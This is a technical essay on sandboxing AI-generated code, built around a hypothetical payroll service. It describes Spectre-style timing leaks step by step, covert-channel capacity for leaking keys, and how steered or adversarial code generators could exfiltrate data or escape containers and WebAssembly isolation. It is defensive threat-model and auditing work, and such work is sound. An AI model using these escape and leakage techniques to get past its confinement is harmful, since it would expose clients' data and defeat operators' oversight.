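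All of these approaches leave the runtime unverified. Of the eleven flaws that the language models found in April, six were in Wasmtime's compilers and five were in the code around them. *WaVe*, by Johnson, Laufer and colleagues, addresses the surrounding code with a WebAssembly runtime designed for verification. An operator could combine such a runtime with a verified compiler, but would still have to prove or review every function added for the payroll.

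## Limiting time, memory and timing leaks

A payroll program that passes a sound type checker and compiles correctly can still loop forever, use up the host's memory, or leak the director's salary by taking longer to finish when the salary is higher. An operator has to control each of these separately. Enforced limits on time and memory are enough for the first two, but timing leaks are much harder to stop.

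### Budgets, deadlines and memory caps

An *instruction budget* limits how many instructions a program may execute. The compiler inserts code that subtracts from a counter, for example on each pass through a loop, and the program traps when the counter reaches zero. Wasmtime calls its version "fuel". If the program is deterministic and receives the same inputs, it stops at the same instruction every time, so an auditor can repeat the run. Updating the counter adds a little work to every loop.

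A budget measures time only roughly. An engine that deducts one unit per instruction deducts as much for an addition as for `memory.fill`, which can overwrite the program's whole memory. A call to a host function may also use one unit but start a long database query, so the host has to deduct units for its own functions too.

A *deadline* stops the program after a fixed time. It also limits the time spent in slow host functions if the host can interrupt them. But a busy server does less work in ten seconds than an idle one, so the same program may finish on one run and fail on the next. An operator can set a budget for repeatability and a later deadline in case the budget doesn't stop the program.

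A limit has to apply to everything the program does. Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' JavaScript and WebAssembly, allows 10 milliseconds of processor time on its free plan and normally up to 30 seconds on its paid plan. In *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026) kept a single invocation running for more than 20 hours by using a feature for long-lived objects and sending it regular signals.

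A WebAssembly module can declare a maximum memory size, but the generator writes that declaration, so the host needs its own cap. Memory is allocated in 64 KiB pages, so a cap of 100 MiB is 1,600 pages. Each program should have a separate allowance. If two programs share one, the first can send a bit by filling it or leaving it empty, and the second can read the bit by checking whether its own memory request succeeds.

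Linux can cap the processor time and memory of native code as well, so these limits are not a reason to restrict the language. WebAssembly's advantage is that an operator can run many small programs in one process and limit each by a repeatable instruction count.

### Languages in which every program terminates

Lean normally accepts a recursive function only if it can prove that the function terminates, often because each recursive call receives a smaller argument. The keyword `partial` lifts this requirement, so a host that relies on termination has to reject code that uses it.

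Suppose an accountant wants to know whether a bank payment matches the combined salaries of some group of employees. A model might write this function:

```
def canMatch : List Int → Int → Bool
  | [],        target => target == 0
  | s :: rest, target =>
      canMatch rest target || canMatch rest (target - s)
```

For each salary `s`, the function tries leaving it out and then including it. Both calls receive a shorter list, so the function always terminates. But each call can make two more, and if no group matches, a list of $n$ salaries takes $2^{n+1} - 1$ calls. Ten salaries need only 2,047 calls, so a quick test wouldn't reveal the problem. Sixty need about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$, which takes 73 years at a billion calls per second.

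A host therefore needs a budget even if every program in the language terminates. A proof that the program finishes within a stated number of steps would be more useful, because the host could reject a slow program before running it.

### How speculative execution leaks memory

A processor often reaches a branch before it has the data to decide which way to go. According to *Spectre Attacks* (2018), the processor guesses the likely path and starts executing the instructions there. If the guess was wrong, it restores its registers to their earlier state. The discarded work still leaves traces in the cache, the small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Designers had assumed that such work was harmless.

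Suppose the host keeps a database password in the same process as the generated payroll program, and the compiler has put a bounds check before every array access. A hostile program could still read the password:

1. The program reads an array many times with valid indexes, so the processor learns to expect the check to pass.
2. It then supplies an index that leads to the password. The processor guesses that the check will pass and loads one byte of the password.
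3. Still working on that guess, the processor uses the byte to choose one of 256 places in the program's own memory and loads from it.
4. The processor discovers that the check failed and discards the byte, but the chosen place remains in the cache.
5. The program times a load from each of the 256 places. The fastest one reveals the byte.

The bounds check worked, and the program never received the password directly. Proofs of memory safety usually cover registers and memory but not the cache.

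Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues studied these attacks while defending V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser (*Spectre is here to stay*, 2019). They concluded that in most languages with a timer, on most processors then in use, an attacker could write a well-typed function that reads any bit in the process's memory. Such an attack could start from a bounds check, a function call or a `switch` statement.

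They also proved that a coarse clock cannot prevent this. A load from the fastest cache might take 3 cycles and a load from the next level 12. At 3 GHz, the difference is 3 nanoseconds, too small to measure with a clock that ticks every 1,000 nanoseconds. But if the program repeats the operation 334 times, the differences add up to more than one tick. A coarser clock only slows the leak, because the program needs more repetitions.

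The researchers found a software defence against wrong guesses about branches and proved it correct for a simplified processor. The compiler adds code that combines every address with a value that becomes zero after a wrong guess, so the program can then load only from a harmless location. However, processors also guess whether a load depends on an earlier write. If that guess is wrong, the load may return an old number where the program expects an address, even if the processor guessed every branch correctly. The researchers found no effective software defence against this. Protecting just the stack slots where V8's compiler keeps temporary values would have required a complete redesign of the compiler's back end, and the browser's millions of lines of C++ would have needed defences too.

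Their conclusion concerns secrecy. Speculative execution can reveal memory but cannot change it, so the language can still prevent a program from overwriting Ann's salary. The attack also gives the payroll program nothing new if the process contains only the salaries the program would receive anyway. Keeping passwords and other clients' records out of the process is therefore a useful precaution with any language.

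### The cost of defences

A *fence* is an instruction that makes the processor wait instead of guessing. Fences are simple to insert but very slow. In *Swivel*, Disselkoen, Moghimi and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid most fences by changing how a compiler translates WebAssembly. Swivel divides the program into straight-line blocks of code and masks every memory access within a block, so even code run on a wrong guess stays inside the sandbox.

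A hostile program can also train the processor's predictors to make wrong predictions while another program or the host is running, causing that program or the host to leak its own data. Swivel's randomised version makes this attack harder by placing each sandbox at an unpredictable address, while its deterministic version aims to rule the attack out.

| Defence | Test | Running time compared with no defence |
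|---|---|---|
| Fence at every branch | V8, Octane benchmark | 2.8× |
| Masked array indexes | V8, Octane | 1.10× |
| Masking after any wrongly guessed branch | V8, Octane | 1.19× |
| Fence after every load | WebAssembly, SPEC 2006 | 12.5× |
| Fewest fences an algorithm could find | WebAssembly, SPEC 2006 | 2.8× |
| Swivel, software only, randomised | WebAssembly, SPEC 2006 | 1.03× |
| Swivel, software only, deterministic | WebAssembly, SPEC 2006 | 1.47× |
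| Swivel, newer Intel features, deterministic | WebAssembly, SPEC 2006 | 1.96× |

The V8 figures come from Mcilroy and colleagues. Disselkoen and colleagues measured the others in June 2020 on a 2.7 GHz Intel Tiger Lake processor, using WebAssembly programs compiled by Lucet. The two benchmarks contain different programs, so the table cannot be used to rank a V8 defence against a WebAssembly one.

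For short programs, Swivel's deterministic version can be faster. On a web server that filled in an HTML template, throughput fell from 4,810 requests per second to 2,900 with the deterministic software version and to 803 with the randomised one, which must copy the program's code for each new sandbox. For image classification, which takes seconds, the randomised version barely reduced throughput, while the deterministic one nearly halved it. A payroll program that adds up 500 salaries is closer to the HTML case.

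Swivel's guarantees hold only if the host process contains no secrets of its own. Every version except the deterministic one that uses Intel features also requires the operator to turn off hyperthreading, which runs two threads on one processor core. Ordinary engines offer less protection. A developer's comment in Bytecode Alliance's *Stream* (2022) listed protections in Wasmtime for memory, table and branch-table accesses, but none yet aimed at the indirect-jump predictor.

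Chrome's developers moved websites into separate processes instead, so that a program has no address for another site's memory. Most of the overhead comes from starting processes and switching between them. For a service with thousands of customers per machine, this overhead was a reason to keep all of them in one process.

### Recent attacks

Cloudflare Workers made that choice and tried to keep hostile programs from measuring time. The clock that a program reads does not advance until the program performs input or output. Programs cannot start threads, so they cannot use a counter in a second thread as a timer. A monitor looks for signs of an attack and moves suspicious programs into their own process.

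Schwarzl and colleagues, some of whom work at Cloudflare, defeated all of this on the production system. Their program got the time over a network connection from a native timer program, which they ran on the same machine through another Cloudflare service. It amplified the timing differences until this timer could measure them, and it read a login token from a test program in the same process. The monitor didn't stop the attack because it acted only after a program had finished, and theirs kept running. The leak reached 12 bits per second with 99.16% accuracy, compared with 2 bits per minute in an earlier attack. The researchers ran the tests at night, when the machines were less busy. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness.

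Cloudflare's repair relies partly on hardware. The company assigns each customer's memory one of about 12 protection keys, and the processor blocks access by any program that holds a different key. With random assignment, a program would have the same key as its victim about one time in 12, so Cloudflare also arranges memory to ensure that neighbouring sandboxes never share a key.

Engines that compile programs as they run have another weakness. VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) explains that a processor's branch predictor can retain a jump's old destination after the engine has deleted that code and put new code in its place. VUSec used this to attack the Linux kernel and, according to Linuxiac's *New Spectre-v2 BTR Attack Can Leak Linux Kernel Memory*, also demonstrated the technique in Firefox through WebAssembly, without building a full exploit. A host that compiles and discards many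 generated programs may reuse code memory in the same way. In response to the attack, Linux now clears the predictor when it allocates memory for code compiled at run time, while Mozilla is concentrating on site isolation, according to Phoronix's *Branch Target Reuse, BTR*.

Native isolation has had similar failures. The Linux attack went through classic BPF, which Linux also uses for seccomp, the system-call filter that protects many native sandboxes. In another attack, two MIT researchers bypassed defences that clean the predictor before the kernel uses it, by interfering in the short gap between the cleaning and the use. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Spectre v2 mitigations* gives a leak rate of 5.47 bytes per second from the kernel of an AMD Zen 2 machine. AMD has released a patch, but Intel plans no further defence because it considers real attacks too dependent on special conditions,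 according to Digital Trends' *MIT researchers found a new Spectre attack*. TechRadar's *New Spectre-based CPU vulnerability allows guests to steal sensitive data* describes VMScape, an attack that can leak secrets such as disk encryption keys across the boundary of a virtual machine.

These attacks weaken the case that separate processes are a complete solution, but they are still safer than a shared one, because an attacker in a separate process has to make the victim or the kernel leak its own data, while an attacker in a shared process can try to read the victim's memory directly.

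### The capacity of a covert channel

A generated program that can read a 256-bit encryption key could leak one bit per run by finishing early for 0 and late for 1. If the observer reads every bit correctly, the program reveals the whole key in 256 runs.

Noise slows this down. The *capacity* of a channel is the highest average number of bits per use that a sender can transmit with an error rate as low as desired. If noise flips each bit independently with probability $p$, the capacity is

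$$C = 1 + p \log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

With 10% of bits flipped, this gives $1 - 0.332 - 0.137 \approx 0.531$ bits per run. Sending 256 bits reliably therefore takes at least about $256 / 0.531 \approx 482$ runs.

Getting close to that minimum requires a complicated error-correcting code. A simpler method is to send each bit five times and take the majority value, which needs 1,280 runs and leaves about two wrong bits on average. An attacker who can test whether a key works can easily fix two wrong bits, because there are only 32,640 pairs to try flipping.

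A limit on the number of runs protects large secrets better than small ones. In 100 noisy runs, the program can send at most about 53 bits, which leaves too much of the key to guess. But any whole-dollar salary below $1 million fits in 20 bits, which the program can send in about 38 runs. As with released totals, the limit has to cover all of a generator's programs combined.

A program can send more than one bit per run if the observer can distinguish more than two finishing times. Suppose the deadline is ten seconds and there is no noise. The number of bits per run is then at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes, including a time-out:

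| When the host responds | Possible outcomes | Bits per run | Runs for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as the program finishes, measured in milliseconds | 10,001 | 13.3 | 20 |
| At the next whole second | 11 | 3.5 | 75 |
| Always after ten seconds, with an answer or a time-out | 2 | 1 | 256 |
| Always after ten seconds, for programs proved to finish in time | 1 | 0 | impossible through timing |

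These figures cover only timing, and the permitted answer can leak more bits. In the last row, a proved time limit helps with secrecy by removing the time-out as a signal. A fixed response time makes every caller wait ten seconds, which is acceptable for a monthly payroll but not for a web page.

It also hides the running time only from whoever receives the answer. Another program on the same machine may still detect changes in the cache or in its own speed, as Lampson described in 1973.

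A restricted language makes such observations harder. Native code can often read the processor's cycle counter and start a thread that counts, but a WebAssembly program can do neither unless the host provides the ability. Disselkoen and colleagues had to add instructions for reading the counter and emptying the cache before running their test attacks, although they note that real attackers could find substitutes. A payroll program without a clock, threads or a network connection would need an outside observer to do the timing. The observer could be the generator, if it sees when the answer arrives, or a second program that shares the processor. To block the second program, the operator has to keep other clients' code off that processor while the payroll runs and clear the caches and predictors afterwards, whichever language the payroll program is in.

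## Auditing a complete design

Vendors often describe a whole chain of protections in one claim, such as "generated code runs in a secure sandbox". An auditor has to take that claim apart again, and five questions help:

1. *What is the property?* "Secure" is too vague to test. "The program reads no salaries except those of the client it works for" is specific enough, because anyone can describe a run that would break it.
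2. *Which programs does the claim cover?* It may cover every program the checker accepts, a single program with a proof, or only the programs in a test.
3. *What are the premises?* They include the trusted base, the host's settings and the behaviour of every function in the interface.
4. *Which of these can an attacker influence?* The generator writes the input to the checker and the compiler, and chooses the arguments of every call. Anyone who can type into a payroll record may in turn influence the generator.
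5. *What is the evidence for each premise?* It could be a proof, a test, a record of repaired flaws or just the vendor's word. It must also apply to the version and settings in use. The proofs about Cranelift's rules were correct, for example, but users were running newer rules.

Moon and Varshney give an unusually full answer to the third question for their verified agent framework. Besides effect exclusivity, their premises are the written policy, the relations that connect the abstract model to the real one, the Dafny verifier and compiler, and a small piece of code that passes in the model's actions. Dafny checks the proof, but an auditor needs separate evidence for each of these premises.

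Agrawal's shorter checklist covers whether generated code can read secrets, use the network, reach files outside its workspace, see other users' data, or consume unlimited time and memory. These are good questions about access and resources, but they leave out what the code can reveal through the answer it is allowed to return. Agrawal considers the threats of broken code, overly helpful code and prompt injection. An operator who expects an adversarial generator must also ask what happens when the sandbox has a flaw.

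### The premises behind each guarantee

This table lists what has to be true for each kind of confinement to provide each guarantee:

| | Isolated native code | WebAssembly | Capability-tracking source language | Programs with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | The kernel or hypervisor has no exploitable flaw the program can reach | The engine translates memory accesses correctly | The checker is sound, and the compiler and runtime preserve its guarantee | The proof checker is sound, and the proof describes the code that runs |
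| Access | The filter and namespaces cover every route to a resource | Each import does only what the operator intends | No permitted library reaches a resource without a capability | Every effect passes through functions the specification describes |
| Information flow | The host gives the program no secret that its outputs may not carry | As for native code | Secrets arrive wrapped, and trusted functions have no hidden effects | The specification compares pairs of runs and counts everything the observer sees |
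| Resource use | The kernel's limits cover every process the program starts | The engine's limits also cover work in host functions | Something outside the language enforces the limits | The proof bounds the steps and memory, and the bounds match real costs |
| Timing | The host hides the finishing time and keeps observers off the processor | As for native code, with no secrets in the engine's process | As for WebAssembly | The machine model includes time, caches and speculative execution |
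| Correctness | The host can check the answer independently | As for native code | As for native code, except for rules the types express | The specification states what the operator wants |

A design can combine entries from different columns, such as WebAssembly to isolate memory and the kernel to enforce a deadline. No column has an easy defence against timing attacks. Cloudflare's *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) says that no complete defence against Spectre is known for isolates, processes, containers or virtual machines.

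### Ten thousand payroll programs a day

Suppose a service runs 10,000 generated programs a day to calculate payroll totals for many client firms. Its operator claims that, whatever the model writes, each program reads only one client's salaries, changes nothing, reveals nothing except one 32-bit integer, and stops within ten seconds.

This claim is too weak even if it is true. If a client has 500 employees who each earn less than a million dollars, each salary fits in 20 bits and the whole payroll in 10,000 bits. A generator that sees the answers could extract the payroll in 313 runs. The service therefore has to limit the number of answers per client, whichever confinement it uses.

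In the containers-only design, the model writes Python, and each program runs in a new container with one client's salary file, no network connection and no passwords. A trusted launcher accepts one integer and destroys the container after at most ten seconds.

A careless generator can do little damage here. The deadline ends an endless loop, and a stray copy of the salaries disappears with the container. A wrong total can still get out, but the claim does not cover whether totals are correct.

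A steered generator might try to send the salaries to an address it found in a payroll record, which fails if the program has no network access. But the record could also contain a finished exploit, such as the 732-byte script for Copy Fail. The generator would only have to copy it into the program, so a steered generator can be as dangerous as an adversarial one when someone else has written the exploit.

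An adversarial generator looks for such an exploit itself. If the program can reach even one kernel flaw from its container, the guarantee no longer holds, and the program can read every client's payroll on that machine. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) warned that the kernel flaw Copy Fail gave attackers administrator rights across cloud environments, including Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers.

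By contrast, a careless generator producing 10,000 programs a day would take about 274 years on average to trigger a kernel flaw that one program in a billion hits by accident.

This design relies only on a typed language. The model now writes Scala in safe mode. The host compiles each program and runs it in the service's main process, which also holds the database password. The host gives the program one function, which returns the next salary, and the program must return an integer.

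The compiler rejects a careless program that prints the salaries to a log, but it accepts one that keeps adding to a list until the process runs out of memory, which also stops every other client's program. The containers protected better against ordinary mistakes of this kind.

Types give more protection against a steered generator. A program that would send the salaries does not compile. A translation of the Copy Fail script also fails to compile, even on a machine with the vulnerable kernel, because it has no capability to open the kernel's encryption interface.

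An adversarial generator needs only one flaw in the checker, the compiler, the runtime or a library function marked `@assumeSafe` to write a program that can access everything in the process, including the password to every client's records. Even without such a flaw, a well-typed program can use speculative execution to read the password if it finds a way to measure time. The evidence for this design is also limited, because safe mode has no complete proof and little track record.

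The service compiles each program in one disposable container and runs the result in another. The second container holds one client's salaries and no password. The service loads everything the program needs, then applies a system-call filter that allows little more than returning the answer and exiting.

The container now stops the program that uses up memory, and the compiler stops the program that tries to send data. An adversarial generator gains almost nothing from a type checker flaw alone, because the container holds only salaries that the program could read anyway. If it has only a kernel exploit, it can't make the necessary calls from Scala. To escape, it needs flaws in both layers, and the kernel flaw must be reachable through the few calls that remain.

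An attacker can search for flaws in the two layers one at a time, as with two proof checkers, so the second layer adds to the work rather than multiplying it. But a type checker and a kernel have less in common than two proof checkers that follow the same rules. Compilation is a weaker point, because a program that exploits a compiler flaw could take over the first container and pass on unchecked code, leaving the second container as the only barrier.

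A single fault can still break this design if it lies in trusted code outside both layers. If the launcher puts the wrong client's file into the container, the program reads another firm's salaries even though the type checker and the kernel both work correctly. The auditor should therefore spend a good deal of time on the launcher, which is small and which nobody outside the service will test.

The second layer is practical at this scale. Varda, Pai and Gupta write in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* that a container takes hundreds of milliseconds to start. At half a second each, starting 20,000 containers a day takes under three hours in total, spread across all the service's machines. The post, which advertises Cloudflare's faster alternative, also warns that operators may be tempted to reuse containers for several tasks. In this service, reuse could let one client's program read the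 previous client's salaries.

### Firefox and RLBox

Firefox combines similar layers, although people write the untrusted code it runs. According to Mozilla's *WebAssembly and Back Again* (2021), desktop Firefox runs each website in its own restricted process, but attackers routinely combine two flaws, one to take over the process and another to escape it.

*RLBox* adds a boundary inside the process, around third-party libraries. One of them, Graphite, draws complex fonts. Mozilla considered it too small for its own process, but a malicious font could exploit a flaw in it to take over the page that loaded the font. Mozilla compiles such libraries to WebAssembly, translates the result into C and compiles that with the rest of the browser. The library then can't jump to unexpected parts of the browser or access memory outside its own region.

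The browser still uses the library's output. *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer*, a set of slides on RLBox, points out that an attacker can compromise an application that trusts a library's output. RLBox therefore gives that output a special type to remind programmers to check it before use.

RLBox later failed at that check. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes an escape that AI models found in 2026. It used a gap in the code that verifies values passing from the library to the browser. WebAssembly's limits on memory and jumps did not prevent the escape, because the browser accepted a bad value.

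Several researchers had earlier escaped the process sandbox by altering *prototypes* in the browser's privileged process. Prototypes are shared objects from which other JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla changed the design to make these prototypes unchangeable by default, instead of repairing each escape route separately. In the logs of the 2026 search, its engineers saw the models try this kind of attack many times and fail.

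An auditor also has to check which build of Firefox is running. Mozilla's *RLBox sandboxing* lists six libraries that RLBox isolates by default. Builds for some less common processors, and builds whose developers opt out, run those libraries as ordinary native code. Mozilla's automated tests do not cover that configuration, so an auditor can learn little about it from evidence about the normal build.

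### Cloudflare Workers

Cloudflare runs programs from thousands of customers on each machine, and now offers the same system for AI-generated code. Varda and his co-authors acknowledge that security flaws are more common in V8 than in typical hypervisors, so Cloudflare surrounds V8 with other layers. Cloudflare's *Security model* explains their purposes:

- *Isolates* in V8 keep customers' memory separate within one process.
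- *Cordons* group customers by trust, so that a free account never shares a process with a large company.
- An outer sandbox blocks all access to files and the network, in case a program takes over the process.
- A *supervisor* outside the sandbox releases a customer's code and secrets only to a process that presents the right key.
- *Proxies* carry web requests in and out, and refuse requests to Cloudflare's internal services.

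The outer sandbox is stricter than an ordinary container, which usually has to read its program from disk. Cloudflare loads V8 first and then, before any customer's code arrives, blocks every system call that involves files. The payroll service could use the same order.

Cloudflare added more defenses after its researchers used the timing attack described earlier to read a secret from another program in the same process. Schwarzl and Pedersen explain in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers* that the company introduced the protection keys, improved its monitor for long-running programs, and adopted V8's own sandbox. This sandbox replaces the memory addresses in a program's data with short offsets, which can't point outside a fixed region even if an attacker corrupts them.

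For these additions, Corry and Gupta's *Safe in the sandbox* also assumes that the attacker cannot run arbitrary machine code, because such code could switch the protection keys off. If a flaw in V8 lets the attacker run such code, the outer sandbox still protects the machine but does not separate customers inside the process. The cordons then limit whose data is at risk.

Cloudflare's documentation also shows why evidence needs a date. It says the company's testers could not build a remote timing attack that worked in production, but Schwarzl and Pedersen's attack did work there.

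### Patch delay

A flaw can be exploited on each machine until someone installs the patch, and publishing the patch can help attackers find the flaw. Cloudflare says it installs V8 patches within 24 hours, but Copy Fail took longer to patch because it was in the kernel.

Arges, Zaman and Islam report in *How Cloudflare responded to the “Copy Fail” Linux vulnerability* that most of the company's servers were still vulnerable when the flaw was disclosed on April 29, because the month-old fix was not yet available for their kernel series. Cloudflare first tried to remove the faulty module, but found in a test data centre that other software needed it. By the evening of April 30, it had instead restricted the module to a list of approved programs. On May 4, it resumed restarting servers with a repaired kernel, a cycle that normally takes four weeks. It found no sign of an attack.

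A payroll service that reacted as quickly would still have run more than 10,000 programs before the block was in place. If it had no such block and updated its machines evenly over four weeks, it would have run about 140,000 programs on vulnerable machines.

With two layers, the service has some protection while it waits. Suppose each layer has a known, unrepaired flaw on 30 days a year. If those days fall independently, both layers are open on an average of

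$$\frac{30}{365} \times \frac{30}{365} \times 365 \approx 2.5 \text{ days a year}$$

An attacker who has a secret exploit for one layer only has to wait for a known flaw in the other, and so has 30 days in which to attack instead of 2.5. The service can remove those days by pausing generated programs until it has installed a repair or a block, since a payroll total can usually wait a day.

Such pauses could become frequent. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025, largely because AI models had become good at finding them. Layers can make some of these repairs less urgent. Mozilla expected RLBox to reduce the rush when someone discloses a flaw in a library it isolates.

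After repairing a flaw, the operator has to find out whether anyone exploited it earlier. Cloudflare searched its logs for the 48 hours before Copy Fail was disclosed, although the flaw had been in Linux since 2017. Agrawal recommends recording what code ran, when, and who triggered it. If the payroll service also keeps the full text of every program, it can search for an exploit months later. At 10 kilobytes per program, a year of programs takes up less than 40 gigabytes.
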